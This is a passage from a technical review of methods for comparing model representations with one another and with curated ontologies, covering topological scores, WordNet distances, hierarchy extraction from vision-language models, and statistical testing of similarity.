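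You and colleagues wanted to determine what different models have in common. Earlier in 2026, Gröger and colleagues had challenged the idea that more capable models come to represent the world in the same way. They found that larger models increasingly agree on each item's nearest neighbours, but that most of the growth in agreement on global measures such as CKA disappears after a correction for chance. They concluded that models converge only locally. You and colleagues object that these measures differ in more than scale, because the local one records which items are neighbours, whereas the global ones compare numerical similarities. The difference in results might therefore be due to comparing links versus distances instead of local versus global structure.

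To separate the two, they compared 12 language models with 17 vision models on 1,024 images and their matching texts from Wikipedia. For each of the 204 pairs of models, they took the best match between any two layers and corrected it for chance. All 204 pairs agreed significantly on links to nearest neighbours (the local score, with k = 10) and on links in the tree (the global score). Larger models generally agreed more on both, and the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968.

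This high correlation partly follows from how minimum spanning trees are constructed. If no two distances are equal, the tree links every item to its nearest neighbour. One link can do this for at most two items, so at least 512 of the 1,023 links in each tree connect nearest neighbours. You et al. acknowledge that individual links can be short. Comparing only the links that don't connect nearest neighbours would better test whether models agree on how the groups relate.

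When they required distances to match as well, agreement fell at about the same rate on both measures:

| τ | Difference in length that halves a link's weight | Local score kept | Global score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No requirement | none | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 100% | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 7% | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.7% | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The last row shows only that few shared links match in length to within about 1 percent. We would hardly expect two independently trained models to match that closely, especially when one processes pictures and the other text. You and colleagues point out that the score has to fall as τ shrinks, so they put more weight on whether larger models still agree more.

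The tendency for larger language models to agree more with vision models also weakens under a distance requirement. Without one, the average rank correlation between a language model's size and its agreement with a vision model is 0.91 locally and 0.77 globally. At τ = 0.1, these correlations fall to 0.38 and 0.39. At the strictest setting, τ = 0.0001, they are 0.29 and 0.13, but the agreement scores there are so close to zero that noise could hide a trend, so the result at τ = 0.1 is more convincing. The evidence is weaker for vision model size, where the correlations at τ = 0.1 are still 0.71 and 0.72.

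You et al. found the same general pattern with 143 pairs of video and text representations, with cosine similarity instead of distance, and with other ways of rescaling the distances. There is good evidence that models agree more reliably on links than on exact distances. It is less certain whether they agree on the large-scale arrangement of concepts, because many of the tree's links are local.

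### Putting a curated table on one side

These results don't directly measure agreement with human concepts, since two models can agree with each other and both differ from people. However, the methods need only two tables for the same items, and one can come from people. That table could contain similarity ratings, numbers of steps in an ontology, or distances that an expert has written down. RTD-lite also works with an incomplete set of links, treating missing ones as infinitely long, if the remaining links connect all the items.

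Using the small ontology as the curated table gives the following scores:

| Measure | First model | Second model | Perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topological RSA (l = 2, u = 4) | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| RTD-lite, average of both directions | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Symmetric RTD-lite | 0.92 | 1.83 | 0 |
| NTS-E | 0.89 | −0.87 | 1 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap (k = 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| H0 skeleton overlap | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

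The first model scores better on every measure, which it could not do on a shape-only test, but its lead on RTD-lite is narrow. After rescaling, cat and dog are 0.5 apart in the ontology but 0.17 apart in the first model. RTD-lite therefore penalises the first model for having tighter groups than the ontology, although the ontology was not meant to specify how tight the groups should be.

It may be sounder to test which items are linked than how far apart they are, mainly because most people can say with confidence that a cat is more like a dog than like a truck, but few could say how many times more. A measure that uses the exact distances in a curated table treats arbitrary numbers as if people had chosen them deliberately. The results on vision and language models add a practical reason, since even models that agree on many links seldom agree closely on their lengths.

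Curated tables contain many ties, which can make a score depend on the order of the items. The ontology puts every animal at distance 4 from every vehicle, so any of four links could join the two groups in its minimum spanning tree. You and colleagues break ties by item order. With the order cat, dog, car, truck, their rule selects cat–car, and the first model scores 2/3. If dog is listed before cat, the rule selects dog–car, and the score rises to 1. RTD-lite and its symmetric version avoid this problem because all of a table's minimum spanning trees have the same total length.

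When the baseline consists only of categories, counting the links between items in different categories is simpler. The tree for Ashoff and Rodu's 64 test paintings has 63 links, and because the paintings are by three artists, at least two links must join works by different artists. A model that keeps the artists fully apart has exactly two such links. Each additional one identifies a pair of paintings that the model places closer together than the baseline would suggest.

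## Checking a model's hierarchy against a written ontology

The statement "a cat is an animal" has a direction, because an animal isn't necessarily a cat. It also names the group that cats belong to. A table of distances records neither the direction nor the group's name, so converting an ontology into distances discards part of its content. The alternative is to extract a named hierarchy from the model and compare it with the ontology link by link.

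### Direction and names

*Hypernym Detection Using Strict Partial Order Networks* (2019) describes hypernymy, the "is a kind of" relation, as asymmetric and transitive. Asymmetry means that if x is a kind of y, then y is not a kind of x. Transitivity means, for example, that if a cat is a mammal and a mammal is an animal, then a cat is an animal. Closeness has neither property, because distances are symmetric by definition and a chain of short distances can connect two very different things.

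The same limit affects embeddings designed for hierarchies. *Hyperbolic Entailment Cones for Learning Hierarchical Embeddings* (2018) points out that a symmetric distance alone can't encode which of two concepts is more general, so it represents "is a kind of" with nested cones.

Ordinary language models may still contain some information about direction, even if the distances between their representations don't. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) put pairs of related words from WordNet into short neutral sentences and trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to identify the relation from a model's activations. Reversing the two words should turn "more general" into "more specific" and vice versa. In Llama 3.1 8B, reversal lowered the probe's accuracy from 88 to 81 percent on one set of pairs and from 89 to 65 percent on the other. Accuracy on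 unrelated words stayed at 91 percent, so the probe captured direction only partly.

Diera and Scherp also found that cosine similarity, which measures the angle between embeddings, barely distinguished synonyms from antonyms in the middle layers. Yet the probe identified up to 98 percent of antonym pairs in Llama, so the embeddings, like SigLIP's, contained a distinction that had little effect on the distances between them.

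### Turning an ontology into distances

The usual way to turn an ontology into distances is to count links. *Evaluation of taxonomic and neural embedding methods for calculating semantic similarity* (2022) traces this method to Rada and colleagues, who in 1989 defined the distance between two medical concepts as the smallest number of "is a kind of" links between them. They argued that this count meets the requirements of a distance: it is smallest between a concept and itself, it is the same in both directions, and going through a third concept never makes it shorter. RSA and persistent homology can therefore use it directly.

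The table of distances doesn't record the direction of the links. In the small ontology, cat and dog are siblings, while thing is cat's grandparent, but the table has a 2 for both pairs because each pair is two links apart.

The count also depends on how finely the ontology divides each part of the domain. Resnik (1995), in *Using Information Content to Evaluate Semantic Similarity in a Taxonomy*, contrasts two single links in WordNet: rabbit ears are a kind of television antenna, and phytoplankton is a kind of living thing. The second link spans a much larger difference in meaning. *Semantic Similarity Based on Corpus Statistics and Lexical Taxonomy* adds that WordNet's plant section is very dense. If someone inserts "feline" between cat and animal, and "canine" between dog and animal, cat and dog become 4 links apart instead of 2, while car and truck stay 2 apart. The H0 deaths change from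 2, 2 and 4 to 2, 4 and 5, even though nobody's view of how similar cats and dogs are has changed.

Resnik's solution was to measure how informative the shared ancestor is:

sim(a, b) = max over shared ancestors c of −log p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability that a noun taken from a large body of text refers to an instance of concept c. If half the nouns refer to animals, cat and dog share one bit of information. Cat and truck share only "thing", which covers every noun and so carries no information. Inserting "feline" and "canine" below animal doesn't change the information cat and dog share, because animal is still their most specific common ancestor.

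On 28 pairs of nouns, Resnik's measure had a correlation of 0.79 with people's similarity ratings, compared with 0.66 for counting links and 0.90 for a typical individual's ratings. Counting links did poorly partly because of its scale. Leacock and Chodorow had proposed taking the logarithm of the path length, which preserves the order of the pairs. Resnik found that their version did better than his on the same task, though his did better on a larger set of nouns. RSA with Spearman's rank correlation gives the same result with or without the logarithm, but RTD-lite does not.

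Both measures can give misleading results for words with several meanings. Resnik's measure rated tobacco as more similar to horse than to alcohol, because "horse" is also slang for heroin. Anyone building a distance table from WordNet therefore has to choose the intended sense of each word first.

### Loops in embedded hierarchies

If an ontology is a true tree, its distance table contains no loops. *Gromov Hyperbolicity, Geodesic Defect, and Apparent Pairs in Vietoris–Rips Filtrations* (2021) proves that the complexes built from the distances in a finite tree collapse to pieces of that tree. *Some results about the Tight Span of spheres* (2021) shows that for any tree-like space, including a tree's leaves taken on their own, each connected piece of the complex can shrink to a point. H1 and H2 are therefore empty, so persistent homology gives no information about a tree beyond H0, which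 is equivalent to single-linkage clustering.

Loops can appear when concepts have more than one parent. In WordNet, nickel and gold come under both metal and chemical element. If all four links were direct, the four concepts would form a square, which contains a loop.

These facts cast doubt on the conclusion of an early study. Cao, Vlontzos and colleagues (2021), in *Topological Information Retrieval with Dilation-Invariant Bottleneck Comparative Measures*, used persistent homology to test which embeddings preserve the structure of a database. They embedded the mammals of WordNet and a hierarchy of human actions from the video collection ActivityNet in five dimensions. They used both ordinary flat space and the Poincaré ball, a curved space that suits trees because the available room grows very fast towards its edge.

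The flat embeddings had loops and voids. The embeddings trained in the Poincaré ball had none, and Cao and colleagues concluded that they had failed to preserve the databases' connectivity. A measure of how well each embedding recovered the "is a kind of" links gave the opposite ranking:

| Data | Flat space | Poincaré ball |
|---|---|---|
| ActivityNet | 94.3% | 97.2% |
| WordNet mammals | 45% | 82.3% |

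The link-based ranking is more convincing for the mammals. Before embedding them, Cao and colleagues linked every concept to all its ancestors, so each one has a direct link to "mammal". Triangles that meet at "mammal" therefore fill any circuit of links, and the graph itself has no loops. The loops in the flat embedding must have come from the embedding process. Cao and colleagues computed persistent homology only for the embeddings. Computing it for the original graphs too would have exposed the problem.

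They did explain why the loops were missing from the Poincaré ball. For two points x and y near its edge, the distance is approximately

d(x, y) ≈ d(x, 0) + d(y, 0) + 2 log(‖x − y‖ / 2)

where 0 is the centre and ‖x − y‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance. If all the points are at the same large distance R from the centre, every pair is about 2R apart. Nearly all the links then appear at once, much as in the equidistant baseline, leaving no range of scales in which a loop could last. But path lengths in a tree behave in a similar way. In the small ontology, every animal is exactly 4 from every vehicle because each path goes up to "thing" and back down. Cao and colleagues accept that the Poincaré ball is useful for databases known to be trees, and recommend flat space when a database might contain important loops.

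### Extracting a named tree from a model

In *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings*, Schwalbe, Keser and colleagues (2026) developed a method that keeps both the names and the direction. It applies to models such as CLIP that place images and text in the same space. They first find the centre of each class, such as cat or truck, by averaging the embeddings of its training images, its text descriptions or both. They then repeatedly merge the two closest groups, measuring closeness by the average cosine distance between their members. This makes the result less sensitive to a single stray class than it would be with single linkage. Each merge creates a parent node whose embedding is the average of its two children's, scaled to length 1.

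They name the parents by embedding descriptions of WordNet entries and matching each parent to a nearby entry, using no name twice. The names make some mistakes easy to spot. For example, in a tree of ten everyday classes built from the image embeddings of Google's SigLIP, bird and deer shared a parent called "avifaunal" (relating to bird life).

The next step scores each link of the tree against an ontology. For a node u, let ρ(u) be the lowest common ancestor, in the ontology, of all the classes below u. For a link from parent u to child v, let δ be the number of links down from ρ(u) to ρ(v). The score is

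S(u → v) = min(1, 2/δ), or 0 if there is no downward path

and the hierarchical consistency of the tree is the average over its links. A step that skips one level of the ontology still scores 1, and a step of four links scores 0.5.

This score is more lenient than it looks. The classes below v are always among those below u, so in a tree-shaped ontology ρ(v) is always ρ(u) itself or somewhere below it, and no link can score 0. For example, the model with dog and car swapped groups cat with car and dog with truck. The lowest common ancestor of each pair is "thing", the same as for the whole tree. The formula doesn't cover a step of zero links, but its limit is 1. The steps from "thing" down to the four classes are two links each and also score 1, so the model gets a perfect score. Adding "feline" and "canine" to the ontology lowers its score only to 0.89. If zero-link steps count as failures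 instead, the model scores 0.67 on the original ontology.

Schwalbe and colleagues also measure how far the whole tree is from the most similar tree that can be cut out of the ontology. They use the tree edit distance, which counts the node insertions, deletions and renamings needed to turn one tree into the other. Dividing by the number of edits needed to delete one tree completely and insert the other puts the result between 0 and 1. Undoing the swap of dog and car takes two renamings. Each tree has seven nodes, so the maximum is 14 and the normalised distance is 0.14. Unlike the link score, this measure registers the swap, but it takes much longer to compute for a large ontology.

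### Accuracy and agreement with ontologies

Schwalbe and colleagues tested nine versions of CLIP, two of SigLIP, and the models ALIGN and FLAVA on images from CIFAR-10 (10 classes), CIFAR-100 (100 classes), ImageNet (1,000 classes) and CUB (200 classes of birds). The reference ontologies were SUMO, OpenCyc and Yago, which are general accounts of everyday concepts. Some large ontologies contain circular chains, in which A is a kind of B, B is a kind of C, and C is a kind of A. The researchers removed a link from every such chain before computing common ancestors.

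One test of how well the trees described the models was to classify images by starting at the top and choosing the closer child at each step. On CIFAR-10 this was 94 percent as accurate, on average, as picking the closest class directly. On ImageNet the figure was only 26 percent. The ImageNet trees were also lopsided. Their deepest branch averaged 51 steps, while a balanced tree would need ten. A binary tree is evidently a poor summary of how these models arrange ImageNet's thousand classes.

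More accurate results tended to agree less with the ontologies. Schwalbe and colleagues correlated accuracy with hierarchical consistency and with an alternative score, which compares each parent's WordNet name with the true common ancestor of its classes:

| Ontology | Correlation with consistency | Correlation with alternative score |
|---|---|---|
| SUMO | −0.46 | −0.46 |
| OpenCyc | −0.22 | −0.32 |
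| Yago | −0.30 | +0.39 |

They interpret the negative correlations with consistency as a trade-off between telling classes apart and organising them as people do. The sign for Yago depends on the score, however, and there is a more basic problem. Each correlation pools 156 results, from 13 models, four collections and three ways of computing the class centres, and the collections differ greatly:

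| Collection | Accuracy, image centres | Accuracy, text centres | Yago consistency, image | Yago consistency, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88% | 83% | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| CIFAR-100 | 66% | 56% | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| ImageNet | 69% | 63% | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| CUB | 75% | 4% | 0.87 | 0.82 |

CIFAR-10 has the highest accuracy and the lowest consistency, while CUB has the lowest average accuracy and the highest consistency. CUB's consistency is probably high because all its classes are birds, so any grouping of them has a fairly specific common ancestor. These differences between datasets can produce a negative correlation even if there is no trade-off between accuracy and consistency for any model. Correlating the 13 models' averages instead gives about +0.36 for SUMO, +0.47 for Yago and 0.01 for OpenCyc. With only 13 models, none of these correlations is significant, but they don't support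 a trade-off. The most accurate model, the higher-resolution SigLIP, also had the highest consistency with SUMO and Yago.

### Image and text encoders

Each of these models has one encoder for images and another for text. Schwalbe and colleagues report that image centres gave accuracies 22 percentage points higher on average than text centres, but text centres gave hierarchies that agreed better with the ontologies. Most of the accuracy gap comes from CUB, where the text encoders could hardly tell the bird species apart. On the other three collections, the gap averages about 7 points. Text centres have only a small advantage in consistency with the ontologies, averaging 0.015 outside CUB, and it varies widely between experiments.

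The trees differed much more than you would expect from these scores. The normalised edit distance between each model's image tree and its text tree averaged 0.56 to 0.65, whereas two random trees with 100 to 1,000 classes are about 0.5 apart. Learning to match pictures with their captions didn't make a model's two encoders group the classes in the same way.

### Moving a space towards a target tree

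Someone who finds a bad hierarchy may want to correct it. Schwalbe and colleagues do this by learning a transformation of the embedding space while leaving the model itself unchanged. They set a target distance for each pair of images:

target = 2 × (distance between the images) + (distance between their classes in the target tree, rescaled) − 2 × (distance between their class centres)

For two images of the same class, only the first term remains, so the method preserves variation within classes while changing how the classes are arranged. The UMAP algorithm finds positions that roughly fit these targets, and a small neural network learns to map any embedding to its new position.

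They tried this on CIFAR-10 with four models, aiming at the valid SUMO trees closest to the models' own. As a test of the method, they also aimed at trees in which two randomly chosen classes had changed places. Accuracy here is the share of test images whose closest class centre is the right one:

| Model | Distance to SUMO trees that remained | Original accuracy | Accuracy after move to SUMO trees | Accuracy after swap |
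|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALIGN | 79% | 80% | 68% | 70% |
| CLIP (ViT-L/14, 336-pixel images) | 73% | 96% | 84% | 86% |
| FLAVA | 71% | 92% | 78% | 79% |
| SigLIP (lower resolution) | 89% | 93% | 82% | 84% |

Moving the models towards the SUMO trees closed at most 29 percent of the distance and lowered accuracy by 11 to 14 percentage points. Schwalbe and colleagues call the loss moderate, but CLIP's error rate rose from 4 to 16 percent. They see the loss as further evidence that accuracy and agreement with an ontology trade off. But in the swaps, moving towards a deliberately wrong tree lowered accuracy almost as much, so much of the loss may come from the transformation, whatever the target. Moving each model towards its own original tree would show how much.

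Moving the image embeddings towards the model's own text tree worked for FLAVA, leaving 13 percent of the original distance, but SigLIP ended slightly further from its text tree than it had started.

### Why word statistics produce a hierarchy

A model may match an ontology without any training on hierarchies. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, argue that a hierarchy can arise simply from which words appear near each other. In Wikipedia, words that are close in WordNet appear together more often than their individual frequencies would predict, and on average this excess falls steadily with distance. They measure it by

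M_ij = 2(P_ij − P_i P_j) / (P_ij + P_i P_j)

where P_ij is the probability that words i and j occur near each other, and P_i and P_j are their separate probabilities. M is zero when the words are independent.

Earlier work showed that word2vec, a simple method of learning word embeddings, approximately recovers the main eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector assigns a value to each word, and multiplying it by M only scales those values by a factor called the eigenvalue. Eigenvectors with larger eigenvalues account for more of the spread between the embeddings. Nava and Wyart's theory assumes that each entry of M depends only on the distance between its two words in the ontology.

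Suppose M is 1 for a word with itself, 0.5 for words two links apart and 0.25 for words four links apart. For the four items, the eigenvectors are then:

| Pattern | cat | dog | car | truck | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common to all | + | + | + | + | 2 |
| Animals against vehicles | + | + | − | − | 1 |
| Cat against dog | + | − | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Car against truck | 0 | 0 | + | − | 0.5 |

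The broad division comes before the finer ones, and the exact values in M hardly matter. Let f(d) be the value of M at distance d. The eigenvalue for animals against vehicles is f(0) + f(2) − 2f(4), and the one for cat against dog is f(0) − f(2). The first is larger whenever f(2) is larger than f(4), which only requires words to appear together less often as they get further apart. In the resulting embedding, cat and dog are 1 apart, as are car and truck, and every animal is 1.22 from every vehicle. The H0 deaths are therefore 1, 1 and 1.22, and the merges form the same groups as the ontology.

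Nava and Wyart prove the general result for complete trees in which every parent has the same number of children and is itself one of the words. Exchanging any two branches below the same parent leaves all the distances unchanged. One can therefore choose eigenvectors that each either vary only with depth or contrast the branches below a single parent. Among the leading contrasts, those higher in the tree have eigenvalues at least as large as those lower down.

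To test this, they turned WordNet into a tree by keeping only one parent for each concept, then sampled binary trees of 15 words. They compared the leading k eigenvectors predicted by the theory with those of actual embeddings:

overlap = (1/k) ‖UᵀV‖²

The columns of U and V are the two sets of eigenvectors, and ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 1 when the two sets span the same space and averages k/15 for random directions. Comparing whole sets avoids a problem with ties, because the cat-against-dog and car-against-truck patterns have the same eigenvalue, so any mixture of the two is equally valid.

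One set of embeddings was word2vec-style, computed from Wikipedia. The other was the unembeddings of Google's language model Gemma 2B, the vectors it uses to score each possible next word. Both sets matched the theory much better than they did with the words shuffled, and the match survived a stricter control that shuffled words only within each tree. Only 21 starting concepts had complete trees of 15 words, but 144 had smaller trees of seven words, and most of these gave similar results. The match was much weaker in the middle layers of Gemma and a small Llama model, though still better than chance.

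The results challenge a functional account of hierarchy in language models by Park and colleagues. In that account, the vector for "bird" equals the vector for "animal" plus a refinement at right angles to it, which would let a model change a bird into a fish without affecting whether it is an animal. Nava and Wyart found nearly the same right angles in embeddings built from the fitted co-occurrence curve alone, so the right angles don't by themselves show that a model has a special mechanism for hierarchies. Nava and Wyart also conclude that usefulness doesn't drive the geometry, but their evidence shows only that word statistics can produce it, not that they are its only cause in Gemma.

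Word statistics may also help explain why Schwalbe and colleagues' text encoders agreed slightly better with the ontologies than the image encoders did. In tests of a language model against WordNet, embeddings built from co-occurrence counts are a more demanding comparison than shuffled labels, because a model can beat shuffled labels by learning only which words tend to appear together.

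## What a statistically significant difference shows

In Ashoff and Rodu's shape-only test, the null hypothesis is that random subsamples of the two spaces produce landscapes with the same probability distribution. A small p-value is evidence that these distributions differ, which is a much weaker conclusion than that the model has not learned the intended structure. In their second paper, Ashoff and Rodu call the null hypothesis "equal semantic structure", which makes it easy to draw the stronger conclusion by mistake.

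### A null hypothesis that is almost never true

Two spaces have the same distribution of landscapes only if their distances agree almost exactly. Suppose truck moves from 6.5 to 6.6 in the running example and nothing else changes. Three of the four subsamples of three items include truck, and the move changes an H0 death in each. This makes the null hypothesis false, although nobody would say the model's concepts had changed. A drawing of three clumps and a cloud of CLIP embeddings differ in far more than one distance, so we can be confident before running the test that the null hypothesis is false.

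The test then mainly measures whether the analyst has drawn enough subsamples to detect the difference. Let m be the average distance between two landscapes from the same space, and a the average distance between landscapes from different spaces. If m is the same for both spaces and each supplies n landscapes, the expected energy statistic is

T = m + n(a − m)

With m = 1 and a = 1.02, T is about 1.2 for n = 10 landscapes per space, 3 for n = 100 and 21 for n = 1,000. If the spaces don't differ, the expected value of T is 1 for any n. An analyst can therefore make a 2 percent difference significant by increasing n. There is no practical limit on n, since there are about 1.8 billion billion ways to choose 32 paintings from 64.

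Ashoff and Rodu cite a proof that the energy test is consistent, meaning that with enough samples it will detect any fixed difference. Consistency is an advantage when each sample is a new observation. Here, generating extra landscapes takes only computing time and adds no new paintings.

The formula also shows that two matching spaces have an expected score of m, rather than zero, if the analyst draws subsamples from each independently. In that case, m is the right standard for a perfect match. Ashoff and Rodu interpret a score of 0 between two languages as exact structural alignment, but an exact zero requires identical landscapes, which in practice means using the same subsamples of items for both languages.

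A large p-value isn't evidence of agreement. With too few landscapes, the test can't produce a small p-value even when the spaces are very different. Correcting for multiple tests makes a non-significant result even more likely, because the correction only guards against false claims of difference. A less sensitive statistic can also miss a real change, as the Wasserstein and Jensen–Shannon distances did in the Llama experiment.

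The useful information is in the size of the score. In one demonstration, Ashoff and Rodu compared a cloud of two clean rings with clouds of three clean rings and three noisy rings. Both differed significantly from the two rings, but only the scores showed that the three clean rings were closer. Their rankings of models also depend on the size of the scores. For comparisons between studies, (a − m)/a would be better than T because it doesn't grow with n. It is 0.02 in the example above and 0.67 when m is 1 and a is 3, although with enough subsamples both differences would have the same tiny p-value.

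### Testing for agreement

To show that a model agrees with a baseline, an analyst has to start from the null hypothesis that the two differ by at least some stated margin. This is called an equivalence test. Rejecting the null hypothesis is evidence that the difference is smaller than the margin. The analyst estimates the difference with a 90 percent confidence interval and claims equivalence at the 5 percent level if the whole interval lies below the margin.

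Suppose the margin is 0.2 on the scale of (a − m)/a, and the estimate is 0.12 with an interval from 0.07 to 0.17. The whole interval lies within the margin, so the two spaces are equivalent by the stated standard. This holds even if the ordinary test gives p = 0.001, because a difference can be real but too small to matter.

The margin is hard to choose because a distance between landscapes has no natural unit. One option is to ask several people to draw the same three clumps and compare their drawings. If the drawings typically differ by 0.1, it makes little sense to require a model to come closer than that to any one of them. The analyst should fix the margin before seeing the results.

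The interval requires a different method from the permutation test, because shuffling landscapes between two spaces only shows how T varies when the spaces don't differ. An equivalence test depends on how the estimate varies when they do. Ashoff and Rodu set no margin, so their scores show which model is closest to a baseline, but not whether any model is close enough.

### Subsamples, new data and new training runs

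The confidence interval also has to include the kind of variation that the conclusion is about:

| What changes | Question | Ashoff and Rodu's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Subsample of the same items | Do these two fixed spaces differ? | The permutation test |
| Items | Would other paintings give the same result? | None |
| Training run | Would the same settings give the same space again? | Three runs of the last stage of OLMo 2, otherwise one run per setting |

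To measure how much the choice of paintings matters, an analyst could split the 64 test paintings at random into two halves and compare the halves using the same model. Any difference would come from the choice of paintings, and with enough subsamples it would probably be significant in the permutation test. A gap between two models that is no larger than the gap between the halves would be weak evidence that one model is better.

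Ashoff and Rodu consider it a strength that small changes in the data barely affect their summaries, but acknowledge that this makes the true sensitivity harder to measure. They add that the problem may be easy to solve in toy examples where the data's distribution is known. Their morphing shapes are such a case. They could draw 312 new images at other points in the sequence, embed them with the same five networks and see whether the ranking holds.

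Synthetic data could change the scores even if the model stays the same. Ashoff and Rodu worry that generated examples will fill the gaps between existing ones, but they also suggest that a change in the summaries might help identify data sets that contain synthetic examples.

Researchers can separate these influences by varying one at a time. Wayland and colleagues describe each trained space by its algorithm, implementation and data set. Comparing spaces that share two of these shows how much the third contributes. Repeated training runs fit this scheme if the random seed counts as part of the implementation.

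The choice of coordinates also matters when an analyst uses only some of them. In *Geometric Stability*, Raju (2026) splits a model's coordinates at random into two halves, computes a table of cosine distances from each half and correlates the two tables. The score is the average correlation over 30 splits. One representation scored 0.903, but rotating it onto its principal axes reduced the score to nearly zero, even though rotation doesn't change distances computed from all the coordinates. The rotation therefore would not affect a topological test that uses all the coordinates, but it could affect one that uses a random half to save computation. A model can also score low and still perform well. DINOv2, a vision model that transfers well to new tasks, was in the bottom quarter of 170 models on five of six data sets.

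### When noise hides the structure

Even with the right confidence interval, a diagram can be misleading if a space has many dimensions. Hiraoka, Imoto and colleagues (2024), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Persistence Diagrams*, analyse a fixed number of points whose real structure occupies a few dimensions, with independent noise in all d of them. If the noise in each coordinate has variance ν, squared distances are approximately

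(observed distance)² ≈ (true distance)² + 2νd

The second term is the same for every pair, so as d grows, it swamps the differences between pairs. With noise of standard deviation 0.25 in each of 768 coordinates, 2νd is 96. The typical distances in the running example then become:

| | True distance | Typical distance with noise |
|---|---|---|
| First H0 death (cat–dog) | 1 | 9.8 |
| Second H0 death (car–truck) | 1.5 | 9.9 |
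| Third H0 death (dog–car) | 4 | 10.6 |
| Largest distance (cat–truck) | 6.5 | 11.8 |

Dividing by the largest distance gives deaths of 0.84, 0.84 and 0.90, compared with 0.15, 0.23 and 0.62 without noise. The equidistant baseline has three deaths of 1, and Hiraoka and colleagues prove that the points tend towards this equidistant arrangement. A space with real groups can therefore look almost structureless, and the stability theorem helps little against noise in so many coordinates.

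For H0, Hiraoka and colleagues show that the bottleneck distance between the true and observed diagrams grows with the square root of d. For loops, the distance stays bounded, but a loop's birth and death both move to ever larger scales as d grows. Because its lifetime stays limited, the lifetime becomes negligible compared with the scale. The true loop therefore appears close to the diagonal, where an analyst would probably dismiss it as noise.

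Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023), in *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*, tested loops and voids but not H0. They placed 1,000 points on a circle of radius 1 and added noise of standard deviation 0.25 to every coordinate. Their detection score was the difference between the two longest loop lifetimes, divided by the longest. With straight-line distances, they could not detect the circle above about 30 dimensions. The points far outnumbered the dimensions, so the problem isn't confined to small samples.

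In two dimensions, noise moves some points into the middle of the circle, so the hole fills in early. In 50 dimensions the middle stays empty, but the loop is hard to detect because noise makes all the distances too similar. Methods designed to cope with stray points may therefore fail in high dimensions, and several did in Damrich and colleagues' tests.

The painting test used H0 with 64 points in 768 dimensions, so Hiraoka and colleagues' H0 result is the relevant one. Their theorem doesn't transfer directly, because CLIP always produces the same embedding for a given picture and its coordinates are correlated, so the paintings may vary in far fewer than 768 independent directions. Differences unrelated to the artist, such as subject matter, take the place of noise. The more directions these differences spread over, the closer the space comes to the equidistant baseline.

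Stronger adaptation may have moved CLIP away from that baseline by pushing different artists' paintings further apart, or by reducing the variation among paintings by the same artist. Measuring the average distances within and between artists before normalisation would show how much each effect contributed.

### Principal components and spectral distances

One remedy is to discard most of the dimensions, which Hiraoka and colleagues do with normalised principal component analysis. This method finds the directions in which the points vary most, keeps the first few, and puts the coordinates along them on a common scale. They prove that, with Gaussian noise, the distance between the true diagram and the diagram of the compressed data stays bounded as the number of dimensions grows.

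Their proof also shows that when the number of dimensions is very large and the number of points is fixed, noise dominates the compressed points. The diagram may therefore not resemble the true one, even though the distance between them is bounded. Damrich and colleagues object that the method requires the true number of dimensions, which is rarely known in practice. Concepts such as artistic style may not have a true number of dimensions.

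Damrich and colleagues instead keep all the dimensions and change the distance. Nearest neighbours remain informative even when distances have become similar, so they link each point to its k nearest neighbours and measure how easily a random walker can travel through the resulting network. One such measure is effective resistance:

resistance(i, j) = (average steps from i to j + average steps from j to i) / (2 × number of links)

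Two points joined by a single link have a resistance of 1. Adding a second route through a third point lowers it to 2/3. Points in a densely connected region are therefore close together, while one stray link across a circle only slightly reduces the distance between its two sides. In large networks, uncorrected resistance depends almost entirely on how many links each point has, so Damrich and colleagues use a corrected version. They also test diffusion distance, which compares where random walkers from two starting points are likely to be after a fixed number of steps.

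These spectral distances detected the noisy circle in 50 dimensions and did better than the alternatives on most of the other artificial shapes. The exception was a torus, where effective resistance did no better than straight-line distance and diffusion distance did poorly until the researchers sampled more points. The spectral distances also scored highest on six sets of gene-activity measurements in which biologists expect cycles. Damrich and colleagues have no proof that the method works in general, and they report each distance at its best settings.

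Effective resistance is also harder to use for concept groups, because it requires a connected network and a model that separates its concepts well may produce a disconnected one. The 64 test paintings include about 21 by each artist. If a model separates the artists completely, linking each painting to its 15 nearest neighbours gives three separate networks. The analyst would have to link each painting to more neighbours or add links between the groups, and that choice would affect the gap the test is meant to measure.

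### Calibrating a score by shuffling the items

Item-matched scores allow a more direct correction for chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, shuffle the items in one space many times and recompute the score each time. They set a threshold c that only about 5 percent of the shuffled scores exceed, and rescale the observed score s as

calibrated score = max(0, (s − c) / (s_max − c))

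where s_max is the highest possible score. A score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.3 becomes 0.29. A perfect score remains 1, and anything at or below the threshold becomes 0.

The correction matters because wide models can score well by chance. If two sets of embeddings are independent, the covariance between a coordinate of one and a coordinate of the other should be close to zero. For standardised coordinates, the expected square of this covariance is 1/(n − 1), where n is now the number of items. Measures such as CKA add up these squares, so if the embeddings have d₁ and d₂ coordinates, the expected total is d₁d₂/(n − 1). More coordinates therefore raise the chance score. The expected overlap between sets of k nearest neighbours is k/(n − 1), which doesn't depend on the number of coordinates. For 10 neighbours among 1,024 items, it is about 1 percent.

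Depth can inflate scores too. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 layer pairs and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the deeper models have more chances to score well by luck. Gröger and colleagues apply each shuffle to all the layers at once and record the best match, so the significance threshold accounts for the number of pairs compared.

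They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models to test the claim that more capable models have more similar representations. These are the correlations between similarity and the language model's capability:

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

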